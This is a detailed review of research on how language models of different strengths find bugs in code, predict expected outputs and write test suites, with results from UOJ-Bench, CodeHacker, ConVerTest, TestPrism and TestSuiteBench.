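The lowest exposure score among the 19 models in TestCase-Eval, 29.0%, is about three times the best score in the REFUTE table. Several of those models are small, and both benchmarks draw on Codeforces contests from roughly the same year, so REFUTE's low scores must be due in large part to its choice of programs.

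The human experts scored 37 points higher when they could read the program they were trying to break. But for 16 of the 19 models, one input aimed at a particular program succeeded less often than one general-purpose input did against the whole pool. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the exposure task uses a selected sample of the incorrect programs, which may be harder than the pool. The experts faced the same two tasks, though, and still improved. These models seem to have relied mostly on inputs that tend to break programs in general, and made little use of the code.

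General-purpose inputs work well on typical mistakes. Twenty inputs from Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, exposed 92.1% of the incorrect programs. These inputs work less well on programs that fail late in the official tests. Qwen3-32B's exposure score fell from 52.7% on the programs that fail earliest to 33.2% on those that fail latest.

TestCase-Eval provides little evidence about how a model's ability to write tests depends on its ability to code, because Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of the problems each model could solve.

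### How much reasoning matters

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does report both abilities. Its targets were incorrect Codeforces submissions that had passed the tests in a public dataset, so the easiest bugs were already gone. The model worked inside an agent, a program that let it run code, try several kinds of attack and revise a failed attempt up to five times.

Shi and colleagues ran some of the models with and without extended reasoning, which gives a stronger and a weaker version of each. They measured the solve rates below after adding their new tests to those already in the dataset.

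| Model | Problems solved | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 81.6% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5-Mini, reasoning | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, reasoning | 76.5% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 59.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 47.5% | 10.0% |

Without reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 solved about a quarter fewer problems but broke almost two thirds fewer programs. Shi and colleagues conclude that hacking, or finding an input that breaks a program, is a reasoning task. The agent's tools made less difference. GPT-5-Mini's hack success rate fell from 51.4% to 46.6% without the chance to revise failed attempts, and by about one percentage point without the random and extreme-size tests.

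These results are discouraging for weak testers. Qwen3-32B without reasoning solved 58% as many problems as DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning, but broke only 15% as many programs. Still, solving ability doesn't precisely predict how many programs a model can break. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash solved almost the same share of problems, but GPT-5-Mini broke nearly 50% more programs.

### UOJ-Bench

The best current test of the REFUTE result is UOJ-Bench, which Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Problem Solving*. It measures solving directly instead of estimating it, and it doesn't exclude programs that random inputs can break.

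The benchmark takes its name from the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese competitive programming site. Users there can hack programs that have already received full marks, and the site adds each successful hack to its tests. UOJ-Bench uses this history for three tasks:

- **Generation:** the model writes a program for one of 672 problems, which has to pass the standard tests and the tests added after hacks.
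- **Hacking:** the model receives an incorrect human program and writes a script that prints a counterexample. In 479 of the programs the fault is overt, meaning that the standard tests catch it. In the other 1,046 it is covert, which means that the program passed the standard tests and a user broke it later.
- **Repair:** the model fixes an incorrect program while changing no more than a tenth of the code. There are 500 programs with overt faults and 216 with covert ones.

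The table gives single-attempt success rates. The GPT-5.2 figures combine results from Xu and colleagues, who list them separately by problem type and give none for overt faults.

| Model | Solves | Breaks, overt | Breaks, covert | Repairs, overt | Repairs, covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 44.0% | – | 58.6% | – | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.8% | 61.4% | 44.2% | 53.6% | 48.2% |
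| GPT-5 (high) | 25.6% | 50.7% | 36.9% | 43.8% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 51.8% | 38.2% | 41.4% | 32.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20.7% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.2% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 18.8% | 40.3% | 25.4% | 26.2% | 24.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7% | 12.1% | 9.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2.4% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

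Every model found failing inputs for a larger share of the programs than the share of problems it solved, even when the faults were covert. This appears to be the opposite of the REFUTE result.

But the solving and hacking scores come from different mixes of problems. Half of the generation problems are at the hardest of four difficulty levels, compared with 42% of the programs with covert faults. Some problems also account for many of the hacked programs.

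For two models, it is possible to remove this difference. Xu and colleagues report how often Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B broke a program with a covert fault when they had solved the underlying problem, and how often when they had failed to. Those percentages imply the following counts:

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem and broke the program | 301 | 67 |
| Solved the problem only | 203 | 134 |
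| Broke the program only | 161 | 144 |
| Did neither | 381 | 701 |
| Total | 1,046 | 1,046 |

Gemini broke 44% of the programs and had solved the underlying problem for 48% of them. GPT-OSS broke 20% and had solved the problem for 19%. On matched problems, breaking a subtly wrong program was therefore about as hard as solving the problem. These results show neither the large gap that REFUTE reported nor the large advantage for hacking that the overall scores suggest.

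A model can sometimes break a program for a problem that it can't solve. Gemini broke 30% of the programs whose problems it had failed to solve, and GPT-OSS broke 17%. About two thirds of GPT-OSS's successful hacks were on such problems. These figures slightly overstate how often this happens, because each model had only one attempt at solving each problem and might have solved some on another try.

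Being able to solve the problem still helps. Gemini found failing inputs for 60% of the programs when it had solved the problem, twice its rate when it hadn't, though some of that difference arises because models tend to solve the easier problems. Even when it had solved the problem, it missed 40% of the bugs, which fits REFUTE's finding that knowing a correct solution isn't enough to find an input on which a wrong one fails.

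### Easy problems and hard ones

The balance between solving and hacking changes with problem difficulty. Each cell below gives the share of problems solved, followed by the share of covertly faulty programs broken.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Ultrahard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 89% / 88% | 77% / 76% | 51% / 56% | 27% / 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% / 88% | 80% / 63% | 47% / 45% | 19% / 31% |
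| Kimi K2 Thinking | 89% / 70% | 56% / 39% | 24% / 27% | 5% / 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78% / 58% | 40% / 36% | 12% / 19% | 2% / 12% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 33% / 24% | 9% / 8% | 0.4% / 5% | 0% / 4% |

All nine models solved more than they broke at the easy and medium levels, and broke more than they solved at the ultrahard level. (The easy level has only 18 problems and 33 hacked programs, so its figures are rough.)

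A likely explanation is that solving an ultrahard problem requires a complete and efficient algorithm, while a counterexample may need only one case that somebody else's attempt neglected. On an easy problem, the algorithm is easy to find, but a bug that the standard tests missed can still be obscure.

REFUTE found no clear relation between a problem's difficulty and a model's chance of finding a failing input for a program written to solve it. However, a relation would have been hard to detect, because Sinha and colleagues divided their 324 programs into five groups. At a success rate of 8%, a model would find failing inputs for only about five programs in each group.

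Memorised solutions may also have raised the solving scores. Xu and colleagues found that Gemini and GPT-OSS solved fewer of the more recent hard problems, but broke programs at about the same rate on old and new problems. UOJ publishes its problems and submissions, but not its hidden tests. On problems that no model has seen, hacking scores would probably compare somewhat better with solving scores.

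### Stronger coders are better hackers

The nine models rank in almost the same order at solving problems as they do by the number of covert faults they expose. The only exception is GPT-5, which did slightly better at its default reasoning setting than at the high one. Claude Opus 4.5 probably scored low because of how the researchers ran it. It wrote about 1,900 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, compared with 22,900 for Gemini, which suggests it answered without extended reasoning.

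Newer models have continued to improve at hacking. In *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 broke 77% of the programs with covert faults.

A weaker coder is therefore usually a weaker hacker, but on UOJ-Bench the relative gap between models is smaller in hacking than in solving. GPT-OSS solved 32% as many problems as Gemini and broke 46% as many programs with covert faults. In the CodeHacker experiment, the gap was larger in hacking. Problem difficulty may explain the different results, since the models in the CodeHacker experiment could solve most of the problems, whereas UOJ-Bench includes many on which a weak coder's solving score is close to zero but it can still find some bugs.

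The weaker model, GPT-OSS, was also better at finding counterexamples than at repairing programs. Of the 216 programs with covert faults in the repair task, it found a counterexample for 49 and repaired 21. Gemini found counterexamples for 99 and repaired 104, including 42 for which it had failed to find one. A model like GPT-OSS could therefore be somewhat useful as a tester, even if a stronger model had to repair the faults it found.

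### What extra tries can do

Xu and colleagues also let models try repeatedly to break a sample of 100 programs with covert faults. Gemini eventually broke 93, about twice as many as expected from a single try, but some programs were still unbroken after a hundred tries.

One of these programs simplifies a graph by merging many connections into one, and later divides by a number it has accumulated. It works in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division by 998,244,353 counts. The program fails if the accumulated number leaves a remainder of zero, which happens so rarely by accident that a thousand ordinary tricky inputs would be unlikely to trigger it. To trigger the failure deliberately, a tester would have to understand exactly how this program merges connections and then work backwards to a suitable graph.

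When GPT-OSS was given the result of each failed attempt before making the next, it did about as well over ten rounds as it did with ten independent attempts.

However, a cheaper model can make many more attempts for the same money. Based on the prices and average lengths that Xu and colleagues list, one attempt on a covert fault cost about 26 cents with Gemini and 0.06 cents with GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS could therefore make about 400 attempts for the cost of one by Gemini, although each Gemini attempt was only about twice as likely to succeed. Whether those 400 attempts would find more bugs depends on how many of the programs have bugs that GPT-OSS would never find, however often it tried.

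The researchers then tried GPT-OSS on programs with no known bugs. They drew 4,854 human submissions at random from those with full marks on UOJ, and gave the model ten tries at each. It found failing inputs for 200 of them, or 4.1%. The standard tests and every test that users had added since had missed these bugs. GPT-OSS had solved only 12% of the benchmark's problems.

To confirm that a new hack was genuine, UOJ ran the input on its official solution and on all the other submissions with full marks for the same problem, so GPT-OSS did not have to supply the correct output. If the official solution or most of the other submissions also failed, the site treated the input as suspect and called in an administrator.

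## Can a weaker model say what the correct output is?

Unlike UOJ, a company that asks a small model to test new code usually has no official solution to run, so the model has to supply the expected output as well as the input.

Small models seem to have more trouble with a test's expected output than with its input. In *Nexus* (2025), researchers had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, write complete tests from task descriptions, then checked by hand why each incorrect test was wrong. On six benchmarks, between 80% and 91% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output rather than a bad input. Taking the expected output from the program under test doesn't help, because the program's bugs then carry over into the tests. In work cited by *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), this reduced fault detection from 25% to about 14%.

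### Inputs that expose bugs are harder to answer

Prasad and colleagues measured how often models found inputs that expose a bug and how often they gave the correct output, using 170 faulty Python programs written by small models. Each program passed between 50% and 95% of the official tests, so the bugs were fairly subtle. One prompt asked for any valid test of the task, and another asked for a test that the program would fail. The last column below divides the joint score by the attack rate, which gives the share of bug-exposing inputs that came with the correct output.

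| Model | Prompt | Input exposes the bug | Output correct | Both | Output correct when the input exposes the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1 8B | any test | 21.8% | 39.8% | 9.0% | 41% |
| Llama3.1 8B | break the program | 40.6% | 26.9% | 9.6% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | any test | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | break the program | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | any test | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% | 45% |
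| Qwen2.5 32B | break the program | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | any test | 23.9% | 57.3% | 17.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | break the program | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% | 61% |

When the two smallest models aimed at the bug, they exposed it more often but got more of the answers wrong, so their joint scores hardly changed. Prasad and colleagues argue that this happens because the inputs that break a program tend to be edge cases, whose correct outputs are harder to predict. The two larger models kept their accuracy, and their joint scores roughly doubled or more than doubled. On a broader set of 325 faulty programs, though, the output accuracy of the larger Qwen2.5 32B also fell, from 50% to 36%, when it aimed at the bug.

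The gap between weak and strong models is wider for complete tests than for test inputs alone. Qwen2.5 7B's inputs exposed bugs 73% as often as GPT-4o's, but it produced a complete, correct test only 44% as often. Experiments that take the correct outputs from a reference solution, like most of those in the last section, make weak models look better at testing than they would be on their own.

UTGen, a training method from Prasad and colleagues, uses a trusted program during training so that the model doesn't need one later. The researchers started with about 48,000 Python examples whose solutions are very likely correct. The model in training corrupted each solution in two ways, imitating students' mistakes, and tried five times to find an input that made each corrupted version fail. The researchers kept the inputs for which the original and corrupted programs gave different outputs, and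 used the original's output as the expected one. The model then explained why that output was right, and the researchers trained it on the explanations and tests.

Training raised Qwen2.5 7B's joint score from 14.7% to 20.2%, and Qwen2.5 32B's from 29.4% to 34.7%, slightly above GPT-4o's. Most of the 7B model's gain came from more accurate outputs, since its output accuracy rose by 17 points and its attack rate by only 2. After training, about four in five of its tests still had a wrong output, missed the bug, or both.

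### A slow program that's easier to get right

A model that can't predict an answer may be able to write a brute-force solution that computes it, as in the early system *ALGO* (2023).

*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) gives an example of this working on a problem the model couldn't solve directly. The problem asks whether two rows of cards, some of them wildcards, can be rearranged to match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's brute-force solution is far too slow for rows of 200,000 cards, which the problem allows, but for rows of up to ten cards all of its outputs matched the contest website's.

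This is the most direct way for a weak model to test a program it couldn't have written. But it only covers small inputs, so it misses bugs that appear at larger sizes, such as a number growing too big for the memory reserved for it. The palindrome program that compares only the first and last digits would pass every test against a brute-force solution that stopped at 999.

The slow program can also be wrong. In REFUTE's random-search runs, faulty brute-force code caused most of the false counterexamples. *Solvita* (2026), a system for competitive programming, guards against this with a prompt that requires the solver to reproduce the problem's public examples and tells it to prefer an exact small-scale method to a brittle formula. This helps only if the examples cover the case the model misunderstood. A lot of everyday software also has nothing to enumerate. For example, a search can't determine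 which error message a form should display.

### Agreement among several answers

Another approach is to have the model predict the output several times and take the most common answer. Prasad and colleagues used eight predictions for each input and dropped the test if no answer got at least half of the votes. They had Qwen2.5 7B repair faulty programs using its own tests. Using tests from the trained version, it repaired 38% of the programs with voting and 26% without. Voting helped less with untargeted tests, whose outputs are easier to predict (35% against 31%).

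Voting strengthens whatever answer the model already favors. Suppose an input has two plausible outputs and the model picks the right one 70% of the time. A majority of nine votes is right 90% of the time. On an input where the model is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right only 10% of the time. The average over the two inputs is 50% with or without the vote. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that more votes can't remove the failures on questions the model usually gets wrong, although the most common answer may still be right if the wrong answers differ from one another.

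The opposite problem arises when a task allows several correct outputs, because the right answers then split the vote. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) points out that a single common error can win even when most of the answers are correct. Adding other models is only of limited help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

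Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, combined voting with a cross-check against programs, without using a reference solution. Their method, ConVerTest, works as follows:

1. The model writes test skeletons that have inputs but no expected outputs.
2. It completes each skeleton several times, and the most common version becomes the test.
3. Separately, it writes several programs for the task, questions its own work and revises it.
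4. Every program runs on every test. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group, with a score equal to the number of tests passed times the square root of the number of programs.
5. A program from the highest-scoring group serves as the reference, and the tests it fails are thrown out.

The researchers used a real reference solution only to measure the results. The table shows validity rates on two sets of Python problems.

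| Model | Problems | Tests written in one step | After voting | After the cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12 billion parameters | BigCodeBench-Hard | 35% | 51% | 90% |
| Gemma, 12 billion parameters | LBPP | 38% | 53% | 84% |
| GPT-5-Mini | BigCodeBench-Hard | 61% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-5-Mini | LBPP | 70% | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion parameters | BigCodeBench-Hard | 62% | 76% | 91% |
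| Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion parameters | LBPP | 54% | 73% | 88% |

Gemma started far behind the others and ended about level with them. The cross-check removed only 4% to 11% of the valid tests, and mutation scores fell by at most two points. These are the most encouraging results so far for a weak tester that has to work alone.

The scoring rule can still favor faulty programs when several share the same bug. Say there are ten valid tests, and four programs with the same bug pass eight of them. Their group scores 8 × √4 = 16. A single correct program passes all ten and scores 10 × √1 = 10. The method therefore picks a faulty program as its reference and throws out the two tests that expose the bug.

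Misreading the task is a likely source of such shared mistakes. Taherkhani and colleagues examined 100 invalid tests and found that 28 required behaviour that the task didn't specify. Another 15 were based on a misunderstanding of the function's logic, and 12 came from ambiguous or incomplete descriptions.

### Properties that any correct output must have

A tester can also check an output without knowing the right answer. For the palindrome task, two obvious checks are that the output is larger than the input and that it is a palindrome. On suitable inputs, these catch all four faulty programs from the first section. They don't catch a program that skips one palindrome and returns 141 instead of 131 for the input 123.

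A metamorphic relation, which compares the outputs for related inputs, can catch this bug even if the tester doesn't know the right answer. The program returns 141 as the next palindrome after 123. If that were correct, the next palindrome after every number from 124 to 140 would also be 141. But the program returns 151 for 131, so at least one of the two answers is wrong.

A program that never recognises 131 as a palindrome but is otherwise correct would still pass all three checks. A final check that no palindrome lies between the input and the output would catch this bug, but that check amounts to solving the task by brute force.

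Writing good properties takes understanding too. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes a study in which models often wrote properties that were false for the function they were testing or trivial, such as a check that the output has the right type.

### Grading tests on several correct programs

ConVerTest's validity rates rely on one reference program per task. *TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used ten programs for each of 300 tasks: the reference, four correct alternatives and five incorrect programs. Coding agents wrote the tests from the requirements without seeing these programs.

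Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best. On 59.7% of the tasks, its suite rejected the unfixed code and accepted the reference. But the suite classified all ten programs correctly on only 28.0% of the tasks. More than half of the suites that passed the first check therefore accepted an incorrect program, rejected a correct one or failed to run properly.

Li and colleagues didn't rank the models as coders, but they did test some lighter versions of the same models:

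| Test writer | Correct alternatives accepted | Incorrect programs rejected | All ten judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.7% | 79.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 61.3% | 86.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 50.3% | 81.7% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.7% | 70.3% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.0% | 83.7% | 11.7% |

With less reasoning, the share of correct programs that GPT-5.6 Sol accepted fell by 11 percentage points, while the share of incorrect programs it rejected fell by only 4. DeepSeek's lighter model rejected more incorrect programs than its larger one, but it also rejected more than half of the correct ones. Some of the lighter model's apparent success at catching bugs may therefore come from tests that reject almost anything. The Qwen models were an exception. Qwen3.7 Plus accepted more correct programs than Qwen3.8 Max (81%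 against 77%) but caught fewer incorrect ones (49% against 66%).

Two experts examined 286 failed attempts by six models and attributed 50.0% to faulty checks, 34.6% to coverage gaps and 15.4% to errors in running the tests. Besides wrong expected outputs, faulty checks include tests that require details the task leaves open and checks that are too weak. For example, one suite for a bracket parser counted the groups in the output but didn't check their contents. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small sample of 16 cases, where models often rejected correct code because they had added unnecessary checks or overcomplicated a comparison.

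Li and colleagues also tried cross-checking. Three agents each wrote a suite and a repaired program, then ran their suites on one another's programs. A reviewer compared the disputed checks with the requirements, and the agents revised their suites. This raised the share of tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol judged all ten programs correctly from 21.0% to 27.7%. Writing three suites and submitting one at random, without the cross-check, gained less than a percentage point. Comparing tests with independently written programs therefore helps even strong models, but most of their suites still misjudge at least one program.

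### From invalid tests to false alarms

Even after the cross-check, about 12% of ConVerTest's tests are invalid on average. If those errors were independent and each input had only one right output, a 20-test suite would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.88^20) of wrongly rejecting a correct program. To get that chance below 10%, only about 0.5% of tests could be invalid.

Invalid tests probably cluster, however, because a model that misreads a task is likely to write several bad tests for it. If all the invalid tests were for the same 12% of tasks, the tester would wrongly reject only 12% of correct programs. ConVerTest should make invalid tests cluster more, since it keeps only tests that agree with one program. If that program is right, nearly all the remaining tests should be valid.

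In *Automating Autograding* (2024), Alkafaween, Albluwi and Denny had GPT-4 write tests for 26 introductory C problems and ran them on 26,787 student programs. An instructor's solution supplied the expected outputs, which made GPT-4's task easier than writing tests without a reference solution. The tests still rejected about 7% of the correct programs, all of them on just three problems. On the two worst of these problems, GPT-4 had written inputs that the task didn't allow, such as a range whose start came after its end.

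The value of an alarm also depends on how often the coder is wrong. Take a coder that is wrong 5% of the time, and a suite that catches 60% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of correct ones. Of 1,000 programs, 50 are wrong and the suite catches 30 of them. It also rejects 95 of the 950 correct programs. Only 30 of the 125 alarms, or 24%, are real. In general,

```
share of alarms that are real = e·d / (e·d + (1 − e)·f)
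```

where e is the coder's error rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. With the same suite, the share falls quickly as the coder improves:

| Coder's error rate | Real alarms per 1,000 programs | False alarms per 1,000 programs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 10% | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| 2% | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| 1% | 6 | 99 | 6% |

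When the coder improves, the number of real alarms falls because there are fewer bugs to catch. The number of false alarms barely changes, because it depends on the number of correct programs. A smaller share of the alarms is therefore real, and that share falls further if the remaining bugs are also harder to catch.

A false alarm rate of 10% is optimistic given TestPrism's results. Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 79.3% of incorrect programs and did not accept 27.3% of correct ones. At those rates, only 13% of alarms would be real for a coder with a 5% error rate. TestPrism's correct programs were chosen to differ from one another, though, so ordinary code may cause fewer false alarms.

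### What reruns, votes and reviewers can recover

Rerunning a test usually gives the same result. A failure disappears on a rerun only if the program's behaviour varies from run to run, as it did for some of the student programs, which read memory outside their arrays. An invalid test will keep failing correct programs however often it is run.

It can help more to write new suites and reject a program only if at least two out of three reject it. How much this helps depends on how often the suites make the same mistake. The rows below use the 1,000 programs from the example above, 50 of which are wrong.

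| Rule | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suite | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Two of three, all errors independent | 32 | 27 | 55% |
| Two of three, half of the false alarms common to all suites | 32 | 55 | 37% |
| Two of three, all errors common to all suites | 30 | 95 | 24% |

The second and third rows assume that the suites miss bugs independently, which is optimistic because some bugs are hard for every suite to catch. A vote mainly removes accidental errors, such as an arithmetic slip in one expected output, and leaves errors caused by an ambiguous task description.

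Human reviewers can in principle identify every false alarm, since they only have to decide the correct output for one input at a time. In the example, where the coder's error rate is 5%, they would check about four alarms for each real bug they found. If the error rate fell to 1%, they would check more than 17. They would still miss the bugs that raised no alarm, which are 20 of the 50 in the 5% case.

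Alkafaween and colleagues reviewed every program on which GPT-4's test suite and the instructors' suite disagreed. GPT-4's suite alone rejected 3,505 programs. Of these, 36% had bugs that the instructors' tests had missed, and 35% were correct programs that GPT-4's tests had wrongly rejected. The remaining 29% involved ambiguous tasks or unpredictable program behaviour.

Four invalid tests caused 1,224 of the 1,234 false alarms. A reviewer could have cleared nearly all the false alarms by checking one from each of those tests and deleting the test. This works when many programs share one test suite, as in a programming course, but if a model writes a new suite for every program, the reviewer has to find each bad test separately.

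## How the strength of a test suite depends on the model that writes it

Checking a whole application takes hundreds of tests, and the test writer has to decide what each should check. The most detailed evidence on how well different models do this comes from TestSuiteBench, the benchmark of 165 command-line applications described in the first section. Its results show that stronger coders write stronger suites, and that a suite's strength also depends heavily on how many tests the model writes and how good a description of the program it has.

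### How TestSuiteBench makes its mutants

The median application has about 7,000 lines of code and 679 reference tests. Egashira and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write each application's specification from its reference tests, so that it describes every behaviour the tests check. They revised the specifications until gaps or contradictions in the text caused fewer than 5% of the failures in newly generated tests. The median specification has about 5,600 words in 23 sections.

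The mutants come from the same sections and tests:

1. For each section of the specification, an algorithm picks up to six reference tests that check behaviour described there.
2. For each of these tests, a coding agent changes the reference program so that it breaks the rule the test checks.
3. The researchers run the whole reference suite on the resulting mutants. They keep the three per section that best meet two conditions: the intended test fails, and few other tests do.
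4. An agent reworks these mutants so that even fewer of the other tests fail.
5. The researchers drop any mutant that the intended test still misses, or that more than 20% of the other tests catch.

An average of 74 mutants per application remain. The reworking made them much harder to catch, raising the share that failed only the intended test from 32.4% to 73.0%. On average, only 0.17% of the other reference tests catch a given mutant, or about one test in a suite of 679.

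A mutant that fails only on a few specific inputs would be unfair, because no test writer could guess them. One reference test for hostctl, a tool that manages lists of domain names, adds three domains called site1.test, site2.test and site3.test. An agent given no further instructions made a mutant that failed only on those exact names. The researchers therefore told the agent to change the program's logic instead, and the new mutant drops all but the first of three domains, whatever their names.

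### Stronger coders wrote stronger suites

Each model wrote a test suite from only the specification. The researchers told it in the prompt that they would use mutants to grade the suite. In a separate run, the same model wrote its own version of the program, which the researchers ran against the reference tests.

| Model | Mutants caught | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by the model's own program | Cost of a suite |
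|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

The six models fall into three pairs by coding score: Opus and Astra, Gemini and Sol, and DeepSeek and Luna. Every model in a higher-scoring pair wrote stronger test suites than every model in a lower-scoring pair. Within a pair, the coding score is a poor predictor of suite strength. For example, DeepSeek's programs passed only 1.4 percentage points more of the reference tests than Luna's, but its suites caught 9.3 percentage points more of the mutants.

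The validity rate, the share of tests that pass on a correct program, is also a poor guide to how many bugs a test suite catches. Nearly all of Sol's tests were valid, the same share as Astra's, but Sol's caught a quarter fewer mutants.

The ranking of the models is better supported than any claim about whether they differ more in testing or in coding, because the answer to that question changes with the measure. Luna's programs passed 71% as many reference tests as Opus's, and its suites caught only 35% as many mutants, so the gap looks wider in testing when one counts successes. It looks wider in coding when one counts failures, since Luna's programs failed about four times as many tests as Opus's, while its suites missed less than twice as many mutants.

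### More tests and more reasoning

Part of the difference between models is how much they write. Opus's suites were on average 8.9% smaller than the reference suites, and Sol's were 79.9% smaller. Across the benchmark, scores tended to be higher when a model wrote more tests and when the application had fewer behaviours to cover.

The small number of tests Sol wrote could alone explain its score. A random fifth of the reference tests, about as many as Sol wrote, would catch a fifth of the mutants that only one reference test exposes, and between about 24% and 42% of all the mutants, depending on how many tests expose the rest. Sol's 37.7% is within that range, even though the mutants were built around the reference tests. So Sol may have written tests that are each about as useful as a reference test, but too few of them.

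The same explanation doesn't work for Opus. A random sample of reference tests the same size as Opus's suite would catch more than 90% of the mutants, but Opus's suite caught 55.5%. Many of its tests must check behaviour that its other tests already cover, or that no mutant breaks.

Sol also did better when it reasoned for longer (see the first section). At the very high setting it scored 46.5%, which closed about half of the gap between its default score and Opus's score. But Sol then cost more than Astra did at its default setting and still caught fewer mutants.

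Long specifications were a bigger problem for Sol than for Opus. The correlation between the number of sections in the specification and the mutation score was −0.42 for Sol and −0.16 for Opus. If this holds for other models, a weaker test writer would fall further behind as the application gets larger. Splitting the specification and asking for a separate suite for each section might help, but Egashira and colleagues did not try this.

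Some models wrote their own version of the program while working on the tests, without being told to. An automatic search of the agents' logs found signs of this for 149 of the 165 applications with Opus, 58 with DeepSeek and 4 with Sol. Opus also tried making its own mutants for 33 applications. Both habits might help a test writer notice a missing test, but they can't be essential, since Sol made no mutants, hardly ever wrote a program and still did better than DeepSeek.

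### What the weaker suites left out

The first section described a mutant of ast-grep, a code search tool, that ignores the second file when given two. Opus caught this mutant, but Sol missed it. According to the specification, the search command accepts several paths. Sol evidently knew how the command worked, since it wrote a valid test for it, but it didn't test the command with a second file.

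Another mutant is a version of cmatrix, a program that fills the screen with falling characters. One option makes all the characters bold, and another makes only some of them bold. The mutant stops as soon as a user chooses the all-bold option. Opus ran the program with that option and caught the fault, while the closest test in Sol's suite used the other option.

Opus also missed some combinations. Another ast-grep mutant fails to find JavaScript's *await* expressions (instructions to wait for a result) when the user doesn't say which file to search, so a test can catch it only by combining the language, the expression and the missing path. Opus tested *await* in Python and nested code in JavaScript, but always named a file, and Sol never tested *await*.

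Knowing the right outputs would not have helped much with such faults. When Egashira and colleagues let Sol run the reference program while it wrote its tests, its validity rate rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Unlike the small models in the last section, which often found a useful input and then got the expected output wrong, Sol already got most outputs right. Its suites were weak because of what they didn't check.

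Luna might gain more from running the program, since a quarter of its tests were invalid. But if all of these tests became valid and caught mutants at the same rate as its other tests, its score would rise to at most about 26%, still below DeepSeek's. The invalid tests could be aimed at harder cases and so add more to its score than the others, but wrong outputs probably explain only a small part of the gap between Luna's score and Opus's.

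The quality of the program's description made far more difference than the choice of model. For 30 applications with extensive official documentation, when Sol worked from that documentation instead of the researchers' specification, it wrote 40% fewer tests, the share of valid tests fell from 86.7% to 75.4%, and the mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. This was a sixfold drop with the same model, whereas Opus's score on the full benchmark was less than three times Luna's.

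Some of this drop was unavoidable, because a test writer has no reason to check a behaviour that the documentation doesn't mention, however capable the model is. But the result also suggests that a weak model with a detailed specification could write a stronger suite than a strong model with a vague one. Companies seldom have a specification derived from an existing set of tests, so their results with any of these models would probably be worse than those in the table.

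### What several suites catch together

A suite by Opus costs about 350 times as much as one by Luna. If suites missed mutants independently, four by Luna would together catch 58% of them, slightly more than one by Opus, for 12 cents. This estimate is too optimistic because suites tend to miss the same mutants, as the benchmark's overlap analysis shows, although that analysis compares three different models rather than several suites by one model.

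The analysis covers 12,130 mutants and the suites by Opus, Sol and Gemini:

| | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by all three suites | 3,080 | 25% |
| Caught by Opus | 6,584 | 54% |
| Caught by at least one of the three | 7,134 | 59% |
| Caught by none | 4,996 | 41% |

The three models tend to catch the same mutants. The share caught by all three was three times the roughly 8% expected if each model had caught mutants independently. Sol and Gemini each caught about 38% of all mutants, but together they caught only 10% of the ones that Opus missed.

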